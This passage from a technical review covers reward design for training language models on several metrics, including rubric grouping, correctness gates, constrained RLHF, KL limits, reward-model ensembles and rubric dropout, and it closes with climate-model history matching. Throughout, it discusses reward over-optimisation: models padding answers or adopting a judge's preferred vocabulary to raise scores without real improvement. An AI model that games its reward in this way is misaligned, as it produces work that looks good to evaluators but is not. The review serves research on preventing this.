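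Rewarding an answer only if it meets every criterion gives a sparse signal. Suppose a model meets each of 32 criteria 90% of the time, independently. Only 3.4% of its answers meet all of them, so about three quarters of GRPO's sets of eight answers contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. In the actual runs with a single group of criteria, about two thirds of the sets had identical rewards for every answer. With eight criteria to a group, the model in this example would pass each group 43% of the time, and nearly every set of eight answers would include both passes and failures.

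Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as the strict all-or-nothing rule, and so did asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. The strictness may therefore not be what matters. All three methods avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding the results. Missing criteria were also part of the problem, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had argued about the same kind of reversal. Adding one criterion to every checklist, which required the answer to stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2. That is nearly as much as grouping achieved, although the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. With both grouping and the new criterion, appropriateness reached 43.1.

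Even so, the model's answers were less appropriate after training with ProRubric than before. They averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because adding material still raises the score when groups are summed. No physician rated the answers. On an existing set of physicians' labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement, close to the average physician's 0.65, but it did worse on complex responses. It also wrote ProRubric's groups, though groups from another model gave similar results in the one run the researchers tried.

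The collapse was much milder outside medicine. On four general criteria, such as whether an answer deals with the main request first, weighted-sum training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Grouping beat the weighted sum in all four fields, by 7 to 13 points. It did slightly worse on ResearchQA, a test of literature questions that aims for broad coverage, so a designer who wants an exhaustive list has less reason to abandon the weighted sum.

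### Paying for good behaviour only when the answer is right

Some metrics describe how a system works, and designers want them to count only if the result is correct. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The account covers one practitioner's runs on modest hardware, and its reward was a weighted sum with five parts:

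- Correctness is F1, the overlap between the words of the answer and the reference, from 0 to 1.
- Grounding is a bonus for answers that the retrieved passages support.
- Cost is a penalty for each search.
- Redundancy is a penalty for repeating similar searches.
- Action validity is a penalty for malformed search commands.

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong, truncated outputs. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concludes that the form of the reward was at fault, because it rewarded grounding and frugality whether or not the answer was right.

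Verma's replacement puts a gate in front of the four other terms:

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(grounding − penalties)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The factor F1·σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The gate therefore opens gradually, and a half-right answer still earns something for being well grounded. Verma prefers this to a strict yes-or-no gate because it lets the agent learn from answers that are nearly right.

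The formula also gates the penalties, so a system that gives a wrong answer isn't penalised for repeating searches. If the penalties exceed the grounding bonus by more than about 1.37, a perfect answer gets a negative score, while a completely wrong one gets zero.

Some evidence suggests that the gate made the difference, but it is weak. In a later comparison, an ungated version did worse but did not collapse. Training on F1 alone did collapse, with the agent making many needless searches, so dropping the other terms does not solve the problem. The runs that removed one term at a time were incomplete. Measurement error is also large compared with the effect. Two evaluations of the same agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a bigger gap than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma calculates that establishing a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs of each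 version. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence from maths experiments, in which giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy.

A gate fails if the model gets almost everything wrong at first, because the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the gated terms. Verma recommends starting with imitation training or partial credit in that case. Rewards for safety and correct format should stay outside the gate, since a wrong answer must still be safe. Verma also found that normalising each metric separately, as GDPO does, worked badly for this agent, and suggests this was because it gave redundancy as much influence as correctness.

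### Flattening gains on metrics that are already high

Designers can keep the sum but transform each metric first, so that further gains count for less as the metric rises. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) derives a transformation for reward models trained on comparisons. Such a model's score means little by itself, because only differences between answers to the same prompt have an interpretation. If an answer scores r and a chosen reference answer scores r₀, σ(r − r₀) is the predicted probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. The transformed score is the logarithm of this probability:

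u = log σ(r − r₀)

Raising r from 2 below the reference to 1 below it adds 0.81 to u, while raising it from 2 above to 3 above adds only 0.08. With two reward models, an answer that scores 3 above the reference on one and 2 below it on the other has a raw total of 1, which is higher than the total of 0 for an answer that matches the reference on both. After the transformation, the totals are −2.18 and −1.39, so the balanced answer ranks higher. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the two judgements are independent, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on both.

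The result depends heavily on the reference. If every answer scores 3 or 4 points above a poor reference, the transformed scores hardly differ and give little guidance. If every answer scores 4 or 5 points below a very good reference, a gain of one point adds 0.99, so the rule is almost a plain sum. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also undo the flattening, because it magnifies small differences.

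### Ranking metrics by importance

Under a *lexicographic* rule, designers rank the metrics and compare answers on the most important one first. They use the next metric only to break ties. This suits a company that would accept no loss of safety for any gain in helpfulness.

Exact ties are rare with finely graded metrics, so the lower-ranked ones may never count. An answer with a safety value of 0.981 and a helpfulness value of 0.1 would beat one with 0.980 and 0.9. Tuning under this rule also optimises only the top metric, so if refusing every request gives the highest safety value, a policy that refuses everything ranks highest.

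The usual fix for a lexicographic rule is to treat small differences as ties, or to treat every value above a threshold as equally good. Rounding makes the rule equivalent to a weighted sum with extreme weights. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and safety values are rounded to the nearest 0.01, a weighted sum of helpfulness and rounded safety gives the same ranking when the safety weight is more than 100 times the helpfulness weight. The effect of a threshold depends heavily on where the designers set it. If they set it at 0.95 and the safety metric has a typical error of 0.02, an answer with a true value of 0.95 passes only about half the time, and a failure outweighs any amount of helpfulness. A threshold beyond the validated range would train the policy to leave that range.

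### The two-metric example under other rules

None of these rules contains information about where a metric stops tracking the goal. In the two-metric example, raising either metric helps until it reaches 1 and does harm beyond that, and the system must keep x1 + 3·x2 within a budget of 3. The table shows the optimum under each rule for budgets of 3 and 6.

| Rule | Optimum, budget 3 | True value | Optimum, budget 6 | True value |
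|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | (3, 0) | −3 | (6, 0) | −9 |
| Sum after log σ(x − 1) | (2.23, 0.26) | −1.2 | (2.68, 1.11) | −1.6 |
| Product | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (3, 1) | −2 |
| Minimum | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| Lexicographic, x1 first | (3, 0) | −3 | (6, 0) | −9 |
| Lexicographic, x2 first | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 2) | −1 |

With the smaller budget, maximising the lower of the two metrics comes close to the best possible value of 1.67, because the budget is too small to raise both metrics past 1. With the larger budget, this rule raises both past 1, and the system does no better than one that does nothing. Maximising a plain sum with each metric capped at 1 would reach the best possible value in both cases, which is 1.67 with the smaller budget and 2 with the larger.

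## Keeping each metric within its range during tuning

In the two-metric example, capping each metric at 1 gave the best possible result under both budgets, because both turning points were exactly 1. Designers of real systems have to estimate the turning points and keep training from pushing the metrics past them. They also need limits that still work if an estimate is wrong.

### Turning points as targets

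In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used each metric's turning point as its target during training. As far as they knew, theirs was the first study of over-optimisation with several reward models. The models they trained are tiny by today's standards, so the method matters more now than the numerical results.

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was trained to write the next line of everyday conversations from a dataset called DailyDialog. Two metrics compared the model's line with the one in the dataset. METEOR measures how closely the words and phrasing match, and counts synonyms as matches. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as questions, and 0 otherwise.

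Human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used an average of six other text metrics to represent the goal. Three of them measure overlap with the line in the dataset, much as METEOR does, and three measure variety. The researchers chose this average so that over-optimisation would occur, not to imitate human judgement. The study can therefore show whether a method handles over-optimisation, but not how common the problem is or whether people would prefer the results. In one test conversation, a doctor is about to examine a patient with a sore throat. One model's question about what was wrong with the patient's food scored 0.67, nearly as high as another model's question about fever, at 0.70.

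To find the turning points, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained models on one metric at a time, without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then pooled the measurements from all these runs, fitted a smooth surface to predict the evaluation score from both metrics, and took its highest point, which was at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

The joint turning point differed from the two separate ones because the metrics are correlated. A run that maximises METEOR alone also changes the intent score, so the METEOR value at which quality peaks depends on the intent score at that point. The joint point is an estimate because no run had reached it. The estimate needed little data, since the peak stayed in the same area when the researchers used five measurements per run instead of 20.

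#### How the weights adjust

The method replaces each fixed weight with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that training adjusts according to how far the metric is from its target:

change in multiplier = step size × (target − current average)

Suppose the target for approval is 0.6 and its current average is 0.5. Its multiplier rises in proportion to the gap, so approval counts for more in the next update. If approval overshoots to 0.7, the multiplier falls at the same rate. Training also rewards the policy for staying close to its starting point, so moving further away after meeting the targets brings no extra reward.

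The multiplier's lower limit determines whether training can push a metric back down once it passes its target. If the metric only has to reach the target, the multiplier stops at zero, and the metric can still rise along with others. If the metric has to hit the target exactly, the multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes the metric back down.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four ways of using the targets with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a weighted sum.

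| Training objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximise a weighted sum, with a KL penalty | Baseline |
| Minimise the squared distance from each target, with fixed weights | Worse than the two best methods |
| Stay close to the start, with each metric at or above its target | Better than the baseline, but intent drifted past its target |
| Maximise a weighted sum, with each metric at or below its target | Targets respected, but training was unstable |
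| Stay close to the start, with each metric exactly at its target | Best by a small margin at the end of training |

The comparison was fair in that the baseline used the best weights from ten preliminary runs, the same number the researchers had used to find the turning points. The fourth method was unstable, and its multipliers swung widely during training. The researchers suspect that this happened because its objective rewards the same increases that its limits forbid.

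The targets apply to averages, not to individual outputs. A company that sets an approval target of 0.6 could end up with half its answers at 0.2 and half at 1.0, and the flattering half would be far outside the validated range. Capping each answer's score before averaging removes the reward for those answers.

#### Wrong targets, longer training and a single run

Setting the targets 10% below or above the estimated turning points gave worse results than using the turning points themselves. With low targets, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off too early. With high targets, the reward for staying close to the starting model had little effect on training, and the metrics rose past the point where they were useful. Turning points estimated separately for each metric also worked less well than the one estimated jointly, so a team that validates each metric alone may set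 the wrong targets even if each measurement is accurate.

The best weights for a weighted sum depend on how long training lasts, because longer training moves the metrics further. When the researchers trained for three times as long as planned, exact targets worked better than the weighted sum. However, one of the three runs with exact targets became unstable after about twice the planned length. Its METEOR score fell below the target and its evaluation score dropped.

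Finding the turning points took ten runs before the real one, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them during a single run. They used the Nelder-Mead method, a simple search that needs only measured results. With two metrics, it works as follows:

1. It starts with three pairs of targets close to the scores of the untrained model.
2. It trains the model to reach each pair and measures the evaluation score there.
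3. It replaces the worst pair with one on the opposite side of the other two, going further if that helps and less far if it doesn't.

The search took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one, and its results were strong. When BLEU, another overlap measure, was added as a third metric, the search beat the weighted sum with a third of the total training steps. But BLEU was one of the six metrics in the evaluation average, so this test was less independent. The researchers caution that few pairs of targets were achievable in the two-metric setting, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good pair. In one run, the search settled on a local peak and missed the highest one.

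#### Later work with thresholds

Later methods use the same multipliers with newer models, but mainly to enforce limits that the designers choose. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limits the average harmfulness of a model's answers. As intended, the multiplier rose while harmfulness was over the limit and fell once it was under. Looser limits made the answers more helpful but also more harmful, according to two 7-billion-parameter scoring models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts the approach to GRPO. It standardises each metric within a group of answers before applying the multipliers, much as GDPO normalises each metric before adding the metrics together.

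The usual theoretical guarantees for the multipliers cover the average of all the policies that training passes through, but the policy at the end of training may still be swinging around the target. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that nobody can average a large model's parameters this way, and replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds its limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes the updates so that the final policy converges.

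*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* argues that limiting the score, as Moskovitz and colleagues do, has the same weakness as KL penalties because both ignore where the reward model has training data. The paper tested this by separating answers in which every token was plausible given that data from the rest. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving plausible answers but on only 58.1% of the others, and the share of implausible answers grew during training. Two policies with the same average score can therefore differ greatly in how reliable that score is.

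### A cap in the wrong place

The two-metric example shows how much a misplaced cap can worsen the result. As before, each metric helps up to 1 and does harm beyond it, the budget is 3, and the weights are equal. Both metrics have the same cap.

| Cap | Optimum | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | (1, 0.67) | 0.83 | 1.67 |
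| 1.1 | (1.1, 0.63) | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | (2, 0.33) | 1.17 | −0.67 |

Raising the caps from 1 to 1.5 increases the score from 0.83 to 1.0 but cuts the true value from 1.67 to 0.5. Anyone who compared the two settings by score would choose the worse one.

A cap that is 0.1 too low loses 0.07 of true value, while one that is 0.1 too high loses 0.23, three and a half times as much. Designers who are unsure of a turning point should therefore set the cap below their best estimate. With these losses, the expected loss is smallest when the cap has a 2 in 9 chance of being too high. If the best estimate is 1 and its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the cap should be about 0.85. The right margin depends on how steeply true value falls after the turning point, which designers can estimate only if they have measured some outputs beyond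 it.

### Limits on the whole policy

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in any direction, so designers can use it without knowing any turning point. Many PPO systems adjust the penalty's strength β automatically, raising it when the policy is beyond a chosen target distance and lowering it when the policy is closer. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that β then behaves like a Lagrange multiplier with the target distance as its threshold. A target distance is easier to set than a fixed β, because it keeps its meaning when designers rescale the score.

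A KL penalty applies equally to good and bad changes. In the clinical-rubric experiments, a strong KL penalty helped the weighted sum mainly by stopping the model from learning much. A team that relies on a KL penalty alone has to accept either slow progress on every metric or over-optimisation of the weakest one.

Early stopping limits the length of training instead. In its simplest form, developers collect fresh human ratings at regular intervals and stop training when the ratings decline. With several metrics, however, there may be no good time to stop. Suppose that after 1,000 steps any further gain in brevity makes answers worse, while helpfulness keeps improving until step 5,000. Stopping at step 1,000 gives up most of the gain in helpfulness, but by step 5,000 the answers are too short. A cap on brevity would let training continue past step 1,000.

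#### When a limit on distance fails

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) uses a small exact calculation to show when a limit on distance works. The calculation covers a system that can give only five outputs, scored by two alternative metrics, A and B.

| Output | How often the system gives it at first | True value | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
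| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Metric A overrates two outputs that the system rarely gives. Metric B overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The average true value at the start is 0.31.

Best-of-n selection returns a given output with probability F^n − G^n, where F is the probability that the starting system produces an output scoring no higher than this one, and G is the probability that it produces one scoring lower. The next table applies this formula to Wahi's numbers, using KL divergence from the starting system as the distance.

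| n | Distance, metric A | True value, metric A | Distance, metric B | True value, metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 2.95 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.25 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

With metric A, limiting the distance to about 1.1 stops the system at its best. With metric B, the same limit never takes effect. The untuned system already gives the worthless output half the time, so a system that always gives it is at a distance of only 0.69. Any selection with metric B does harm, so the only safe limit is zero.

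Wahi also gives a general guarantee for distance limits. If the metric's error always lies within an interval of width M, tuning can change the average error by at most M·√(KL/2). With M = 1, a KL limit of 1.1 allows a change of up to 0.74. Keeping the change below 0.1 requires a limit of 0.02, which would leave hardly any room for improvement. The guarantee also limits only the change in average error from the starting point, where metric B already overrates the system by 0.44.

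The two faults call for different checks, because each check handles one fault well and the other poorly. A random sample of 100 starting outputs would contain about 50 copies of output a, so even a small validation study would expose the fault in metric B. The same sample would probably contain no copy of output e, so a distance limit is useful there. Designers should therefore check their metrics on ordinary outputs before relying on a KL penalty to handle the unusual ones. The calculation uses invented numbers and no language model, so it can't show which fault is more common in practice.

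Teams that tune a system's written instructions instead of its parameters often limit the number or length of the edits. Such a limit doesn't provide Wahi's guarantee, because a one-line instruction can greatly change behaviour. In a production system that Wahi describes, one change to a prompt raised the share of answers whose reasoning satisfied an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

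### Pessimistic scoring with several reward models

A distance limit treats all unfamiliar outputs alike. Designers can instead train several reward models for the same quality and give less credit to answers on which the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining the scores from five such models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic, because disagreement lowers the combined score.

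Suppose five models score two answers. Four give the first answer 1 point, and the fifth, which has a flaw, gives it 4. All five give the second, plainer answer 1.2. The first answer ranks higher by mean score (1.6 to 1.2), but the second ranks higher by lowest score (1.2 to 1) and by the mean minus half the variance (1.2 to 0.88).

Taking the lowest of several estimates of one metric is different from taking the lowest score across metrics, which protects the weakest aspect of an answer. In a weighted score with four metrics, each metric that comes from a reward model would need its own set of reward models, and the weights would then apply to the lowest estimate from each set.

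Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained the five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. In some experiments they also reversed a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human labellers. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher with noisy labels.

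Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty of β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. This is the best argument for combining the two limits, since pessimism deals with much of the error and lets the policy change more. Four or five reward models worked better than three.

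Running five reward models takes a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used less memory by training one shared network with three separate output layers. They took the lowest of the three outputs as the reward. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this worked about as well as three complete reward models.

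Both experiments relied on gold models. Pessimism also helps only where the reward models make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained all five of their models on the same comparisons, so the models would share any bias in that data, and even the lowest score would be too high. The same problem affects a panel of AI judges that all give higher scores to longer answers. Training the models on data from different labellers should help more than adding more models trained on the same data.

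### Hiding part of the rubric

A rubric usually applies the same criteria at every training step, so a model can learn to satisfy "well organised" by opening every answer with a tidy summary, whatever the answer contains. Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which removes a random share of the criteria at each step, always leaving at least three, and computes the usual weighted score from the rest. All the answers to a prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, since otherwise GRPO would compare answers scored on different criteria. The judge still checks every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

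The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600. The medical and science questions came from benchmarks whose rubrics differed from those used in training.

| Model size | Medical, full rubric | Medical, 30% hidden | Medical, 50% hidden | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% hidden | Science, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
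| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding criteria raised the score in most cases in this table and never lowered it. In a further test on medical questions with the largest model, hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the score slightly, probably because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good. The score on the full training rubric hardly changed under any setting.

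Most of these results come from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, training the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria hidden. The runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, while the model trained on the full rubric scored 23.2. The 3-point gain in the first run disappeared in the second, so the smaller medical gains in the table may be due to chance. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest science model are more convincing.

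Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. One medical rubric has four criteria on why a common elbow injury in small children becomes rarer with age. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all four are hidden only about 6% of the time, so a model that repeats the explanation nearly always earns some credit for it. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides or keeps each group together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report. However, the comparison for the 4-billion-parameter medical model used the later run of each kind, and ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier runs.

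Rubric dropout slows over-optimisation but does not prevent it. On science questions, the largest model's score peaked near step 200 with or without dropout. With the full rubric, it then fell 21.5 points from a peak of 67.5, and with half the criteria hidden, it fell 16.4 points from 69.8. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a much better score than using dropout and training to the end, but a team would have needed the stronger judge's scores to know when to stop.

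## How climate modellers tune against many metrics

Climate modellers also adjust a system until many measurements look right, and some argue against using a weighted score to do it. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells, typically tens to hundreds of kilometres across. Clouds and turbulence are too small for this grid, so the model uses simplified formulas for them. These formulas contain uncertain numbers, called parameters, such as how fast ice crystals fall or how large they must grow before the model treats them as snow. Tuning means choosing a value for each parameter, within a range that experts consider plausible, so that temperature, rainfall, cloud cover and many other outputs match observations. Each comparison with an observation is a metric, and the goal is a model that behaves like the real climate, including in ways that nobody has checked against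 observations.

Much of this work is still manual. *Tuning without over-tuning* (Williamson, Blaker and Sinha, 2017) reports that modelling centres have been wary of automatic optimisation because it can ruin outputs that the tuning ignores. They prefer to change one or two parameters at a time and inspect many metrics by eye. Williamson and colleagues want to automate the parameter search without aiming for a best fit.

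### Why the closest fit may be a poor choice

One reason is that observations are uncertain. The Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that includes the Gulf Stream, moves about 17.5 million cubic metres of water per second, with a standard error of 1.5 million, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 14.5 and 20.5 million. A model that gives 22 million needs tuning, but Williamson and colleagues see no justification for moving a model from 15 to 17.5 million, since the real value may be 15 million. A range of settings fits the data, and there is no special reason to think the one with the smallest error is right.

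Fitting some metrics closely can also make a model's other outputs less accurate. Modellers have no observations of much of what their models compute, and they don't tune to all the observations they have. The parameter setting that best fits the chosen metrics may do so by distorting the other outputs, which Williamson and colleagues call over-tuning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a similar effect on omitted attributes, but their attributes compete for resources, while a climate model's outputs depend on the same parameters.

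Practical simulations are also too short for the deep ocean to settle, which takes thousands of years, so they end while the ocean is still drifting. An optimiser may then select settings whose drift happens to cross the observed value in the final year. Moskovitz and colleagues found a similar problem with their language model, where the best weights depended on how long they trained it.

### History matching step by step

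*History matching*, which Williamson and colleagues also call iterative refocussing, rules out bad settings instead of searching for the best one. It works as follows:

1. Modellers run the model with many combinations of parameter values, spread as evenly as possible over the plausible ranges. This set of runs is an *ensemble*. A common guideline is ten runs per parameter.
2. They fit an *emulator* to each metric. An emulator is a fast statistical model that predicts the metric at settings nobody has run and estimates its own uncertainty, which is small near an actual run and large far from one.
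3. They calculate how implausible each setting is, given the observation and all the uncertainties.
4. They discard the settings that are too implausible.
5. They run a new ensemble in the remaining space, fit new emulators and repeat. Each round is called a *wave*.

The implausibility of a setting on one metric is

I = |observed value − emulator's prediction| / √(Vo + Vs + Ve)

Here Vo is the variance of the observation error, Vs is an allowance for structural error, and Ve is the variance of the emulator's prediction. The usual cut-off is 3, because at least 95% of any distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

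Suppose modellers test three settings against the ocean's average temperature at a depth of 1,405 metres. The observed value is 3.09°C, with a standard deviation of 0.031°C, and they allow another 0.031°C for structural error.

| Setting | Predicted temperature (°C) | Emulator's standard deviation | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| B | 2.75 | 0.05 | 5.1 |
| C | 2.75 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

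An optimiser that minimised this number would choose C, where the prediction is as poor as for B and the emulator is least certain. Williamson and colleagues warn of this behaviour, which resembles the way high-scoring candidates tend to come from outside a metric's validated range. History matching discards B and keeps both A and C. In the next wave, modellers run the model near C, which reduces the emulator's uncertainty there. If the prediction stays at 2.75 and its standard deviation falls to 0.05, history matching discards C as well.

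A high implausibility is therefore good evidence against a setting, but a low one may reflect either a good match or large uncertainty. The applicability domain in molecular design, by contrast, marks the region where a predictor has data on similar molecules. In *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) apply history matching to particle-collision simulators with around 20 parameters. They note that optimisers in so many dimensions tend to settle in local minima, particularly on the boundaries of the space. They also note that a Bayesian calibration always returns a distribution over settings, even when no setting matches the data. History matching can rule out every setting, which shows that the model or the uncertainty estimates must be wrong.

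### Three waves with an ocean model

Williamson and colleagues tested the method on NEMO, an ocean model that many climate models include. They used a coarse version with a two-degree grid and varied 21 parameters. Each wave consisted of 400 runs of 150 simulated years each, and the waves together totalled 180,000 simulated years.

| Wave | Metrics | A setting goes if it fails | Share of the original space left |
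|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature at 8 depths | 3 or more metrics | 22.5% |
| 2 | Temperature at 10 depths, salinity at 5 | 3 or more metrics | 4% |
| 3 | Same as wave 2 | 2 or more metrics | 1.5% |

The rule for discarding settings prevents a good match at one depth from compensating for failures at three others, as it could in a weighted sum. It also prevents a single faulty measurement from ruling out a setting, as it could if settings were judged by their minimum score. Suppose a good setting has a 5% chance of failing each of eight metrics by accident, independently. It then has a 34% chance of failing at least one, but only a 0.6% chance of failing three or more. In practice, errors at neighbouring ocean depths are correlated, so the second figure is probably too low.

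The first wave used only temperature, but salinity in the surviving settings also came much closer to observations. Because salinity was held out at that stage, the improvement suggests that the wave removed settings with faulty physics, not just settings whose temperatures happened to be wrong.

NEMO's standard configuration passed the first wave but failed the second. It was up to 12 standard deviations too cold between 1,500 and 1,800 metres, and more than 12 standard deviations too salty at the surface. The cold error is only a few tenths of a degree, but that is many standard deviations because the estimated uncertainty in the observed average is about 0.03°C. Williamson and colleagues had to estimate that uncertainty because the dataset did not report it. The exact number of standard deviations is therefore less reliable than the finding that the error is large.

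A region that fills only 1.5% of the space can still span most of each parameter's range. If the cuts had fallen evenly on all 21 parameters, each would have kept about 82% of its range. The surviving region is irregular, so whether a value is possible depends on the values of the other parameters. Changing one parameter at a time would explore this region poorly.

The surviving settings were better on global averages but not everywhere. At a depth of 1,405 metres, a representative run greatly reduced errors in the eastern North Atlantic but was slightly worse than the standard configuration in the Southern Hemisphere. Williamson and colleagues also note that researchers have studied the standard configuration extensively, while many features of the new settings remain unexamined. They recommend checking the features that matter for a particular use before adopting one of the new settings.

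Each run takes far more computing time on a finer grid. With only 32 runs of a one-degree version of NEMO, the emulators were so uncertain that a first wave could rule out only 37% of the parameter space. Williamson and colleagues then used runs of the coarser two-degree version as a starting point and the 32 one-degree runs to learn how the two versions differed. This raised the share ruled out to 74%.

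### Structural and compensating errors

A *structural error* is a mismatch that no choice of parameters can remove, because it comes from the model's formulas, missing processes or coarse grid. For instance, a two-degree ocean model could put the Gulf Stream in the right place only for the wrong physical reasons. *Compensating errors* are faults that cancel in a metric, so the metric looks right even though the processes behind it are wrong.

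Tuning can compensate for a structural error by introducing errors elsewhere. Suppose a model has one parameter x between 0 and 1, and two of its outputs both equal x. The observed values are 0.5 for the first output and 3 for the second. The model can match the first observation exactly, but its second output will always be at least 2 too low. If modellers minimise the sum of the squared errors with equal weights, the best value of x is 1, its upper limit. The first output is now wrong by 0.5, and the second is still wrong by 2. The best value of x is also 1 for any other weight above 0.2 on the second output, if the weights add up to 1.

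Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, remove such unreachable targets from the tuning. They ran a version of CAM6, an atmosphere model, 100 times with different values of 34 parameters. In this version, a machine-learning component calculates how rain forms in warm clouds. The targets were six quantities, such as rainfall and the radiation that escapes to space, each averaged over bands of latitude. They left out two cloud measurements from the start because CAM6 was known to reproduce them badly.

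With so few runs, each emulator uses only the two parameters that most affect its target. The method then tries a million combinations of parameter values and checks which match each target to within two standard deviations. A target that almost no combination can match is suspect, so the method drops it. If targets conflict, it drops the one with the most conflicts.

A search can come up empty because it tried too few combinations, even if the model has no structural error. If five parameters must each lie within a particular 5% of their range, only about one combination in three million qualifies, and a search of a million will probably find none. When no combination survives in the later stages, modellers using this method therefore search again with more combinations, usually a hundred times as many, before concluding that the model has a structural error.

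#### Two targets that the model could not match together

None of the 100 original runs matched both the global average of radiation escaping to space and the amount that clouds trap. The first round of tuning still narrowed the parameter space to about 0.3% of its original size. For the second round, Yang and colleagues tried several designs, one of which left out the trapped radiation. The table shows errors in the global averages for one of the best runs from each of two designs, alongside the standard version of CAM6.

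| Run | Radiation trapped by clouds (W/m²) | Radiation escaping to space (W/m²) | Rainfall (mm per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CAM6 | −1.58 | −2.82 | 0.008 |
| Tuned with trapped radiation | −1.17 | −3.36 | 0.014 |
| Tuned without trapped radiation | −5.22 | 0.19 | 0.149 |

Ignoring the trapped radiation nearly eliminated the error in escaping radiation, but it more than quadrupled the error in trapped radiation and increased the error in rainfall about tenfold. Optimising a weighted score would make this trade-off without showing it.

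Global averages can also hide local errors. For escaping radiation, standard CAM6 has a smaller average error than the run in the second row, but its typical local error is larger, at 6.78 W/m² compared with 5.94. The standard version lets too much radiation escape near 40°N and too little elsewhere, and these errors partly cancel. The tuned run had a smaller typical local error than the standard version for all six target quantities.

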